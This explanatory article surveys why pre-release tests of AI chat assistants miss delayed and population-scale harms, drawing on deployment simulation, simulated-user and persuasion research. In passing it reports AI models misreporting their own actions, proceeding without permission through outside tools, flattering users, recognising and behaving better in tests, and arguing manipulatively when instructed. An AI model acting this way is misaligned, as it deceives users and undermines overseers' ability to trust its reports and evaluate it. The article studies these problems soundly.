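# Delayed and population-scale harms of AI that tests before release cannot observe

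## What tests before release measure, and which harms they miss

Delayed harms of artificial intelligence (AI) appear in a person only after repeated use or after time has passed. Population-scale harms can be seen only by comparing or adding up effects across many people. Both are hard to find before a model's release because testers usually check safety by looking at what the model writes or does in response to a chosen input. Examples of these harms include shifts in belief, emotional dependence on an AI (continuing to want its company and being distressed at losing it), less diversity in what people write and think, and errors that many users and institutions share.

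Most of the evidence on these harms concerns chat assistants, which are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to continue a passage. Its developer then trains it further to be useful and to decline some requests. The user and the model take turns writing, and the model's input for each reply includes the earlier messages. Some assistants also act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents called dots. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they stay on all the time and flag changes in a user's email and calendar without being prompted.

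In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists the company's earlier figures for ChatGPT: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. With 1.2 billion weekly users, an effect on one user in 10,000 would reach 120,000 people.

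### How a behavioural test works

A pre-deployment behavioural test gives a model inputs before release and grades its outputs or actions. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will help someone forge a medical prescription. Testers write 500 requests, some blunt and some framed as fiction, and a grader marks each of the model's answers as acceptable or not. The grader may be a person, a fixed answer key or, very often, a second language model with written instructions. If the grader marks ten answers as unacceptable, the score is 2%. The developer can compare that with the previous model's score and decide whether to release the model, retrain it or add a filter.

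Real test suites differ from this mainly in where the inputs come from and how many faults they cover. OpenAI, for instance, keeps a set of "challenging prompts", which are messages from real use that led earlier models to misbehave.

Tests of this kind can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, in a Reuters report carried by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. The Wall Street Journal's fuller account, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes two ways the model did worse than its predecessor. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking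 permission, and at times turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one the company had held back to meet its safety standards.

Both faults are visible in the record of a single task. A grader can compare the model's account of its work with the log of its actions and mark any mismatch before a user is harmed.

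### Matched testing

A test score is useful for a release decision only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Developers have two reasons to doubt that it will.

Test inputs are a poor sample of real ones. Testers choose prompts because they are difficult, dangerous or likely to make the model fail, so a 2% failure rate on those prompts reveals little about how often the failure will occur among ordinary requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.4% of those from real conversations. Most of the tests seemed recognisable by their format, such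 as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

Matched testing is meant to remove both problems by making the test's inputs and conditions of observation the same as in real use, so that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. The most developed version is deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues built at OpenAI. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off just after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count how often each known kind occurs, which gives a forecast of its rate in real use. If the company releases the model, the same graders check the forecast against real conversations.

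The results in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) are encouraging, but some forecasts were far off. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and both methods produced a prediction, simulated deployment gave the correct direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for challenging prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But the forecast was much too low for one fault in the later model GPT-5.4, which used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was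 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in that model, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous release.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If every weekly user sent one message, a fault at exactly that rate would still occur 6,000 times a week. With more computing power, testers could use a larger sample and catch rarer faults.

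A larger sample would not reveal harms that occur outside the model's reply. Deployment simulation takes the user's messages from an old conversation, and the person who wrote them never sees the new reply, so it cannot affect their opinions, mood or habits. Williams and colleagues describe their method as a single-turn approximation that may miss how user and model adapt to each other. They also report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. This result is encouraging for forecasting the model's misbehaviour, but it has little bearing on effects on people, which the forecasts did not cover.

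### Two ways for a harm to escape the test

Tests before release can miss a harm because it takes time to develop. By the tenth or hundredth conversation, earlier ones have already changed the person, and a test that grades replies one by one does not include such a person. Tests can also miss a harm that exists only across people, when each person's exchange is unobjectionable and the harm lies in how the exchanges compare or add up. The table places the four harms on these two dimensions.

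| Harm | Does it need time within one person? | Does it exist only across people? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in belief | Yes, if the change is to matter later | In part: small shifts can add up | A voter asks about a proposed local tax, comes away slightly more in favour, and still leans that way at the vote a month later |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No | A student talks to an assistant every night for a term and cannot settle when the service is down |
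| Loss of diversity | No, though it may deepen with time | Yes | Thirty applicants ask for help with a cover letter, and the employer receives thirty polished letters built the same way |
| Shared errors | No | Yes | Three landlords screen tenants with the same model, which misreads the same gap in one applicant's records, and all three refuse |

Changes in belief are hard to classify because they belong on both dimensions, time and scale. A change that fades by the next morning does little damage, so time matters. But a lasting change too slight for any one voter to notice could still decide a close election if millions of people shifted in the same direction. Emotional dependence is easier to classify because a friend or a doctor could recognise it in one person, given enough months.

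One person's text is never enough to show a loss of diversity. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, a 2026 position paper by Skumanich and Kim with no data of its own, describes a hypothetical writing assistant used by several teams in one organisation. Every text suits its purpose, and only someone who reads across the teams notices that unrelated documents share the same narrative structure. A grader who sees one document at a time would correctly pass them all.

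A test can detect a model's errors, but not how those errors overlap across the institutions that use it. If three landlords each wrongly refuse one good tenant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about one good tenant in 1,000 (a tenth of a tenth of a tenth). If they rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, all three will refuse one in ten, a hundred times as many people. The model's error rate in a test is 10% in both cases.

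Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that unexpected side effects of drugs are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, which is why doctors, patients and manufacturers have to report them to regulators afterwards. Their example is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. A national database of reports helped reveal the link, which led to a warning and an adjusted dose for the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17. The comparison with AI is limited because a vaccine stays the same from one patient to the next, while a chat assistant gives every user a different conversation and its developer may replace the model within months.

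Weidinger and colleagues also distinguish three levels at which one can measure a harm such as misinformation. One can check whether a statement is true from the model's output, but finding out whether people believe it takes a study with people, and finding out how far it spreads takes a study of the wider system in which people pass it on. Behavioural tests work at the first level, as did nearly all of the field's evaluations when Weidinger and colleagues wrote. They cite a count, now three years old, in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of the interaction between people and the system. Stein and Dunlop had made the point about the third level a year before Weidinger and colleagues, arguing in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that capability tests, such as exam questions, "cannot really assess the potential for society-level harms".

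Tests before release can look for early signs of these harms. A grader can score replies for flattery, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, or for discouraging a user from logging off. These scores are useful, but before they can be treated as signs of harm, someone has to show that such replies lead to dependence or false beliefs, and how strongly, which requires measurements on people. Even a perfectly realistic test would not supply this evidence, because it would still grade the reply rather than its effect on the user.

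### Statistical terms

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of chat assistants are lonelier than light users. This is an association, meaning that heavy use and loneliness occur together, but it does not establish that one causes the other. Chatting may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out chatting, or something else, such as a recent move to a new city, may cause both.

A randomised trial can distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to use the assistant or to join a control group that does not. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause. In some trials the control group uses a different version of the assistant, and the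 trial then measures only the difference between the versions' effects.

Studies measure loneliness, belief and mood on different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. On many scales, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it, a change that few would notice in a friend.

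Percentages need similar care. In the forecasting study above, the share of correct predictions rose from 54% with challenging prompts to 92% with deployment simulation. That is a rise of 38 percentage points (92 minus 54), or about 70% of the starting figure.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of participants. In a simple trial with 100 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily fail to distinguish an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from no effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.03 standard deviations on either side.

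## Why a better-matched test does not solve the problem

A developer could use a perfectly matched test to learn what a new model will write to its users next week, but not how those users will have changed in six months. That depends on how people react to the model's replies and what they write to it afterwards, both of which are outside the model.

### How use changes the user

Each conversation with an assistant repeats the same steps. Let hₜ be the user's state before conversation t, meaning the beliefs, moods and habits that matter for the harm in question. Let cₜ be everything else going on in the user's life.

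1. The user writes an input, which depends on the user's state and circumstances: xₜ = W(hₜ, cₜ).
2. The model produces an output from that input: yₜ = M(xₜ).
3. The user reacts and enters the next conversation in a new state: hₜ₊₁ = R(hₜ, yₜ, cₜ).

The cycle then starts again from hₜ₊₁. A behavioural test supplies the inputs and grades the outputs, so it estimates M, the model's part. A delayed harm is a bad value of h after many rounds, and h depends on how people write (W) and how they react (R) as much as on M.

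*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation to argue that good results during use do not determine the state a person is in afterward. One of its examples is an experiment in which Vicente and colleagues gave 86 medical students a diagnostic task, some with an AI's advice and some without. The AI was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult kind. After the advice stopped, the students who had received it kept making the AI's error on their own, although they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had judged correctly. A grader could have caught the error by checking the advice, but only the later, unaided cases could show that the students had absorbed it.

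Two populations could therefore receive identical outputs and suffer different harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Suppose that two groups have this conversation once a day for 50 days, with identical replies, and that each reply raises a person's distrust by one point on a 100-point scale. In the first group, people also talk to friends, and half of the accumulated distrust wears off before the next conversation. In the second group, only 2% wears off. After the 50th conversation, distrust has risen by about 2 points in the first group and 32 in the second. The groups differ only in persistence, the share of an effect that remains at the next conversation, which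 is 0.5 in the first group and 0.98 in the second. Even a test of people's reactions straight after a single reply would have shown the same one-point effect in both.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable gap in advice about health and money. The researchers collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another language model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. Without any information about the user, the rater scored the replies about 5, or safe. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, chronic illness and little support, it scored the same replies about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Adding up to five personal details to the prompts, as real users might, did not fully close the gap. The scores are a language model's judgements, not observed injuries, but they illustrate why realistic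 prompts are not enough, since much of what makes a reply risky for a particular person may never appear in the prompt.

The timing of a user's messages also matters. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the first user may simply be curious, while the second may be getting worse.

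### Why the inputs cannot be matched in advance

So far the two groups in the example have kept sending the same messages, but in practice their messages would soon change. Someone whose distrust has risen by 32 points asks different questions, perhaps more often. Li and colleagues note that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists users' changing behaviour among the reasons why tests before release cannot fully anticipate what a system will do. Over several months, people also take new jobs, fall ill or lose interest in the goal that first led them to the assistant.

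The messages people write in the sixth month of using a model depend on its replies in the first five, so no test set fixed before release can contain them. OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses messages from people whom the current model has already influenced. This works well if the new model affects people in much the same way, and worst if it affects them differently, which is the case a developer most needs to know about. Developers may also mistake an existing harm for normal use. If the current model has already made some users dependent, their messages will reflect that dependence, and the baseline of any test built on them will include it.

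People consult assistants to change something, such as a skill or a bad mood, so a change in the user is not necessarily a harm. The same recursion occurs when a student becomes more confident every week. Before anyone can measure a harm, they have to say which change would count as one.

### Small, rare and shared effects

If a behavioural test leaves out the human reaction, a trial can measure it by giving the new model to volunteers and comparing them with a control group. But such a trial also has limits, which greater realism would not remove.

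Small effects require very large trials. With n people in each of two groups, chance alone typically moves the difference between the group averages by √(2/n) standard deviations, a quantity called the standard error. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For that, the effect d has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives about 16/d² people per group:

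| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

Researchers can reduce the sample they need by also measuring everyone before the trial. If the early scores predict the later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), the required sample falls by about half. The smallest effect in the table would still require 80,000 people per group.

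An average effect as small as 0.01 standard deviations can matter, because it could mean that 99 users in 100 do not change and the hundredth gets worse by a full standard deviation. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, one in 100 would be 12 million people. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup in this way. They add that poorly designed searches for such subgroups produce unreliable findings, so researchers cannot simply look through a trial's data until they find one.

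Statisticians use the rule of three for rare effects. If each user has a probability p of suffering a harm, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A test therefore needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including even one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Even if 1,000 volunteers finish a trial without a single case, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

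A single case would not prove much either, because most serious harms also happen to people who do not use AI. Suppose that 10 people in 100,000 would have a psychiatric crisis during the trial anyway, and that the assistant raises this to 11. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 16 million people in each group. Yet the assistant would cause 12,000 additional crises among 1.2 billion users.

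Interference is a different kind of problem, because recruiting more people does not reduce it. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between Y(1), the outcome a person would have with the assistant, and Y(0), the outcome the same person would have without it. Nobody can observe both, but random assignment allows researchers to estimate the average difference. This definition assumes that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own use. If it also depends on s, the share of other people who use the assistant, the two outcomes become Y(1, s) and Y(0, s). A trial estimates the average of Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), which compares users with non-users in the same society. A government or a conscientious developer needs to know how a society with the assistant compares with a society without it, where everyone's outcome is Y(0, 0).

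The two answers can differ widely. Imagine 1,000 applicants competing for 100 interviews, half of them with an assistant's help. If 75 of the helped applicants and 25 of the others get interviews, a trial will show that the assistant raises a person's chance from 5% to 15%. But if everyone used it, the chance would be 10%, the same as if nobody did. The error can also hide a harm. Suppose so many members of a chess club start spending their evenings with an assistant that the club closes. The members who never used the assistant become lonelier too. A trial in that town might show no difference between users and non-users, although both are worse off than they would have been in a town without the assistant.

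Before release, s is close to zero for the new model. A few thousand volunteers scattered across a country are too few to cause any clubs to close. Researchers can assign whole schools or towns to use a system. This captures interference within each place, but not effects that spread through a national job market or debate.

### Simulated users

Despite these limits, some tests before release may be able to observe these harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) comes close to denying this when it calls harms such as dependence and loss of skill "undetectable in principle via static pre-release content rubrics". That is true of static rubrics, which are fixed lists of criteria for grading text, but a test does not have to be static or leave out the user.

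A developer could have a second language model play the user and run months of conversation in an afternoon. Developers of safety tests already use simulated users for shorter exchanges, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, gives its simulator a series of personas to play. Its early simulated users wrote several well-formed paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the designers instructed later versions to write more like the persona and to leave if the conversation was not helping. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

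Simulated users are useful for studying the model. For example, they can help a tester check whether an assistant that politely disagrees in its first reply still does so in its fiftieth. But a simulator also supplies W and R, the human half of the recursion, which is the half the developer wants to discover.

Simulated users can react very differently from real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' actual next messages in real chatbot conversations with the messages a simulator wrote at the same points. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of assistant messages that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. A simulator running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Its reactions depended mostly on whether the assistant was correct. When the assistant endorsed a position that a judge model rated as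 incorrect, the simulator pushed back 58% of the time and real users 12%.

That is a serious fault in a test of flattery, because the simulated user keeps correcting the assistant and so drops a false belief that a real person might hold on to. Another GPT model and two Claude models did better in Huang's comparison. They adjusted to challenges and endorsements roughly as people do, although all three pushed back too often overall.

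Simulated changes of mind are also unreliable. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on subjects such as universal basic income, before and after showing them three Reddit comments. They then used six models to simulate each person's change. Given people's real starting views, five of the six models showed no detectable overall lean in one direction. However, the simulated people changed their minds more often than real people did, and by smaller amounts. Without real starting views, all six models failed. This matters for long simulations, because each round starts from the simulated views that the previous round produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that the beliefs will drift further from realistic values with each round. Simulations of whole populations converging on one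 opinion would have the same problem.

A simulated trial can go wrong even if its users seem realistic. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated users who both start as a 30-year-old man. One talks to a health coach that discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other to a coach that keeps to generalities. To keep the conversation coherent, the simulator may write the first man as a serious athlete and the second as someone less active. If the second man reports more satisfaction, his coach may be better, or he may have become easier to please. Random assignment prevents this with real volunteers, because meeting the coach does not change their past. Lin and colleagues checked traits that no coach could alter, such as race, and found that they shifted in several families of models. Fixing the most relevant traits in advance reduced the bias.

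Simulated users are better for comparing models than for predicting individuals. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries judge four models, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in a parallel experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, and more capable models did not reliably make more realistic simulators.

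None of these studies lasted for months, so they do not show how well a simulator could predict dependence or a lasting change in belief. A simulator that reproduced six months of change in users of earlier models would be valuable for forecasting the next model's effects. But a developer would first need six months of data on real people to build and check it. The simulator could still miss something new because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, simulations cannot reveal risks that are absent from the simulator's training data.

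### Trials with people before release

A developer can also test an unreleased model with people. Google DeepMind has nearly made this a routine part of evaluation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google published the first results in the model card released with Gemini 3 Pro.

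Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for at least five exchanges with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The model generally changed people's views on policy and investment more than the cards did, but the results for supplements were mixed.

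These trials measure R directly, so developers can observe something about people before release. But each participant had only one conversation, and research ethics ruled out any real harm. The researchers also say that their focus on individuals only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies. Results from one place were a poor guide to results in another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

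The nine experiments had about 1,100 participants on average, or some 370 in each condition. By the formula above, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in an average score. About 6,700 people talked to the model across all nine experiments. If none of them had suffered a particular severe reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still have been as high as one in 2,200.

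Longer trials are possible. Mitchell and colleagues list several that lasted between three and twelve weeks, and the UK AI Security Institute's companionship trial ran for four weeks. Some harms may take longer to appear. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of AI in a hospital, reports that staff's early, speculative worries about losing skill and autonomy became more concrete about six months after the system arrived, although the AI was working well throughout. These are staff reports and not measurements of skill, but they suggest that a four-week trial could have found nothing.

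A six-month trial would also be hard to fit into a release schedule. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation covered four releases in about seven months. At that pace, the results for one model would often arrive after its successor had replaced it. A developer could shorten the delay by applying one model's results to another, but would then need evidence that the two models are similar enough.

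A trial with volunteers is a small deployment. Its result depends on the model, the participants and the setting together, so it can reveal effects that a test of the model alone cannot.

### Scores for flattery and other proxies

A cheaper approach is to score the model's replies for early signs of harm, such as flattery or relationship-seeking (talking to the user as a friend or partner would). These behavioural proxies measure how much the user is exposed to a suspected cause of harm. Researchers still need to measure the link between that exposure and actual harm.

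The manipulation experiments show that developers cannot assume that link. Akbulut and colleagues tested two versions of their model with the same goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. On a proxy that counts such replies, the first version would score more than three times as high. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how often people changed their views or acted on them.

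People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and other features of the conversations may explain them. But a score that counted all tactics equally would be a poor guide to a model's influence.

Users' ratings do not solve the problem. In the experiment with 530 people, Kirk and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences made the models more flattering and more relationship-seeking, and that people rewarded these traits in short tests. If the traits cause harm over months, the more harmful model would score higher on a short test of satisfaction.

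Several proposals for better scores recognise this gap. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls for tests over sustained conversations, because scores for isolated replies miss patterns such as repeated encouragement of dependence. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) similarly notes that a grader may not be able to mark any single output in a harmful series as wrong. Longer tests would improve the measure of exposure. *ImpactBench* also calls for researchers to relate the behaviour to validated outcomes in people, and *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents its pre-release scoring as a complement to research on people, not a replacement.

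A proxy could become very useful if researchers measured its link to the slower harm. If they knew how much dependence followed from a given amount of relationship-seeking over six months, a developer could estimate a new model's effect from its replies alone. Any surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that predicts a slow one, needs a link of this kind. The link can also weaken, for example when a developer trains a model to score well on a flattery test. The training may only remove the phrases that the grader detects and leave the model's effect on users much the same.

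Testers can build proxies for population-scale harms too. They can ask a model for 1,000 cover letters and measure how alike they are, or run two models on the same cases and count the errors they share. These tests provide real information about the harms before release. But the variety of letters employers receive also depends on how many applicants use the model, how heavily they edit its drafts and what they would have written without it.

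### What tests before release can establish

A pre-deployment behavioural test cannot by itself measure a delayed or population-scale harm, however well its inputs match real use, because it does not observe the people who would suffer the harm. Combined with measurements of how people responded to similar models, the test can forecast such a harm. The forecast can only be as accurate as those measurements allow, and it holds only if the new model affects people in a similar way.

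Researchers can observe a harm directly in a volunteer trial before release only if the harm appears during the trial, is large or common enough to detect with the number of participants, and does not depend on widespread use of the system. For a harm that fails any of these conditions, direct evidence can come only from people who use the system after release and from those who live or work with them.

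## Shifts in belief from conversations with AI

Shifts in belief are easier to study than the other three harms, because an opinion can change within fifteen minutes and researchers can ask about it again months later. Most of the large experiments test instructed influence, in which someone tells an AI to argue for a particular view. Unprompted influence occurs when an ordinary assistant's choice of facts, emphasis and wording shifts a user's opinion without anyone intending it. This can occur whenever someone asks an assistant to explain a strike or draft a letter to a councillor, whereas a political campaign using instructed influence has to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

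### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Like Google DeepMind's manipulation trials, a typical experiment asks people to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, but its control group chats with an AI about a neutral topic. If average agreement rises by 14 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1 point after the neutral one, the average effect is 13 points on the scale. This does not mean that 13% of people changed sides.

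Subtracting the control group's change can make an estimated effect much smaller. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among those who used the chatbot and by 7.3 points in the control group, so the chatbot accounted for only 2.6 points of the drop.

An average change in belief doesn't show whether people switched sides or became more or less sure of their view. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident answers also changed how strongly people held a belief, but were less likely to make them switch sides.

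### AI instructed to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, an AI or a human argued by text for one of ten UK policy positions. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

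The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average, and no group of humans matched it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
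| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups in the first two experiments. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years added 6.6 pence.

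The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

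Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This evidence does not fully isolate the number of claims as the cause, because nobody randomly assigned it and a shorter message also has less room for explanation and rebuttal. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in earlier experiments with 76,977 people, which randomly varied the AI's instructions. Telling the AI to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive (10.6 points versus 8.3), and also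 increased the number of claims it made. Adapting the argument to the individual user added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Before release, a developer could therefore use the number of claims as a proxy for a model's immediate persuasive power.

### What remains weeks and months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same statements again, between five and ten months after their conversations (median ten months). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

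About 14% of the AI's effect therefore persisted, although the interval runs from roughly 3% to 26%. This remnant is small, but it is evidence of a real change in opinion, because people who had only wanted to please the researchers, or had answered carelessly, would have had little reason to lean the same way months later. Return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, so dropout probably does not explain the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points.

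The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision.

Earlier follow-ups were shorter. In the 2025 experiments, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), had people discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their own reasons for believing it. The reduction in belief persisted at a two-month follow-up. The effect of correcting a false belief may last longer than the effect of arguing for a policy, because someone who leaves a policy discussion will soon hear good arguments for the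 other side. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to test this.

Some two-week studies report greater persistence. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Right afterward, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and by 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. By this comparison, the effects had shrunk by about 41% and 26%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

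*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's influence grew over two weeks. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and 47 returned for the follow-up. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell by 0.50 points immediately and by 0.67 points after two weeks. But ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms also fell, by 0.03 and then 0.20 points. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, so the effect persisted but did not clearly grow. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

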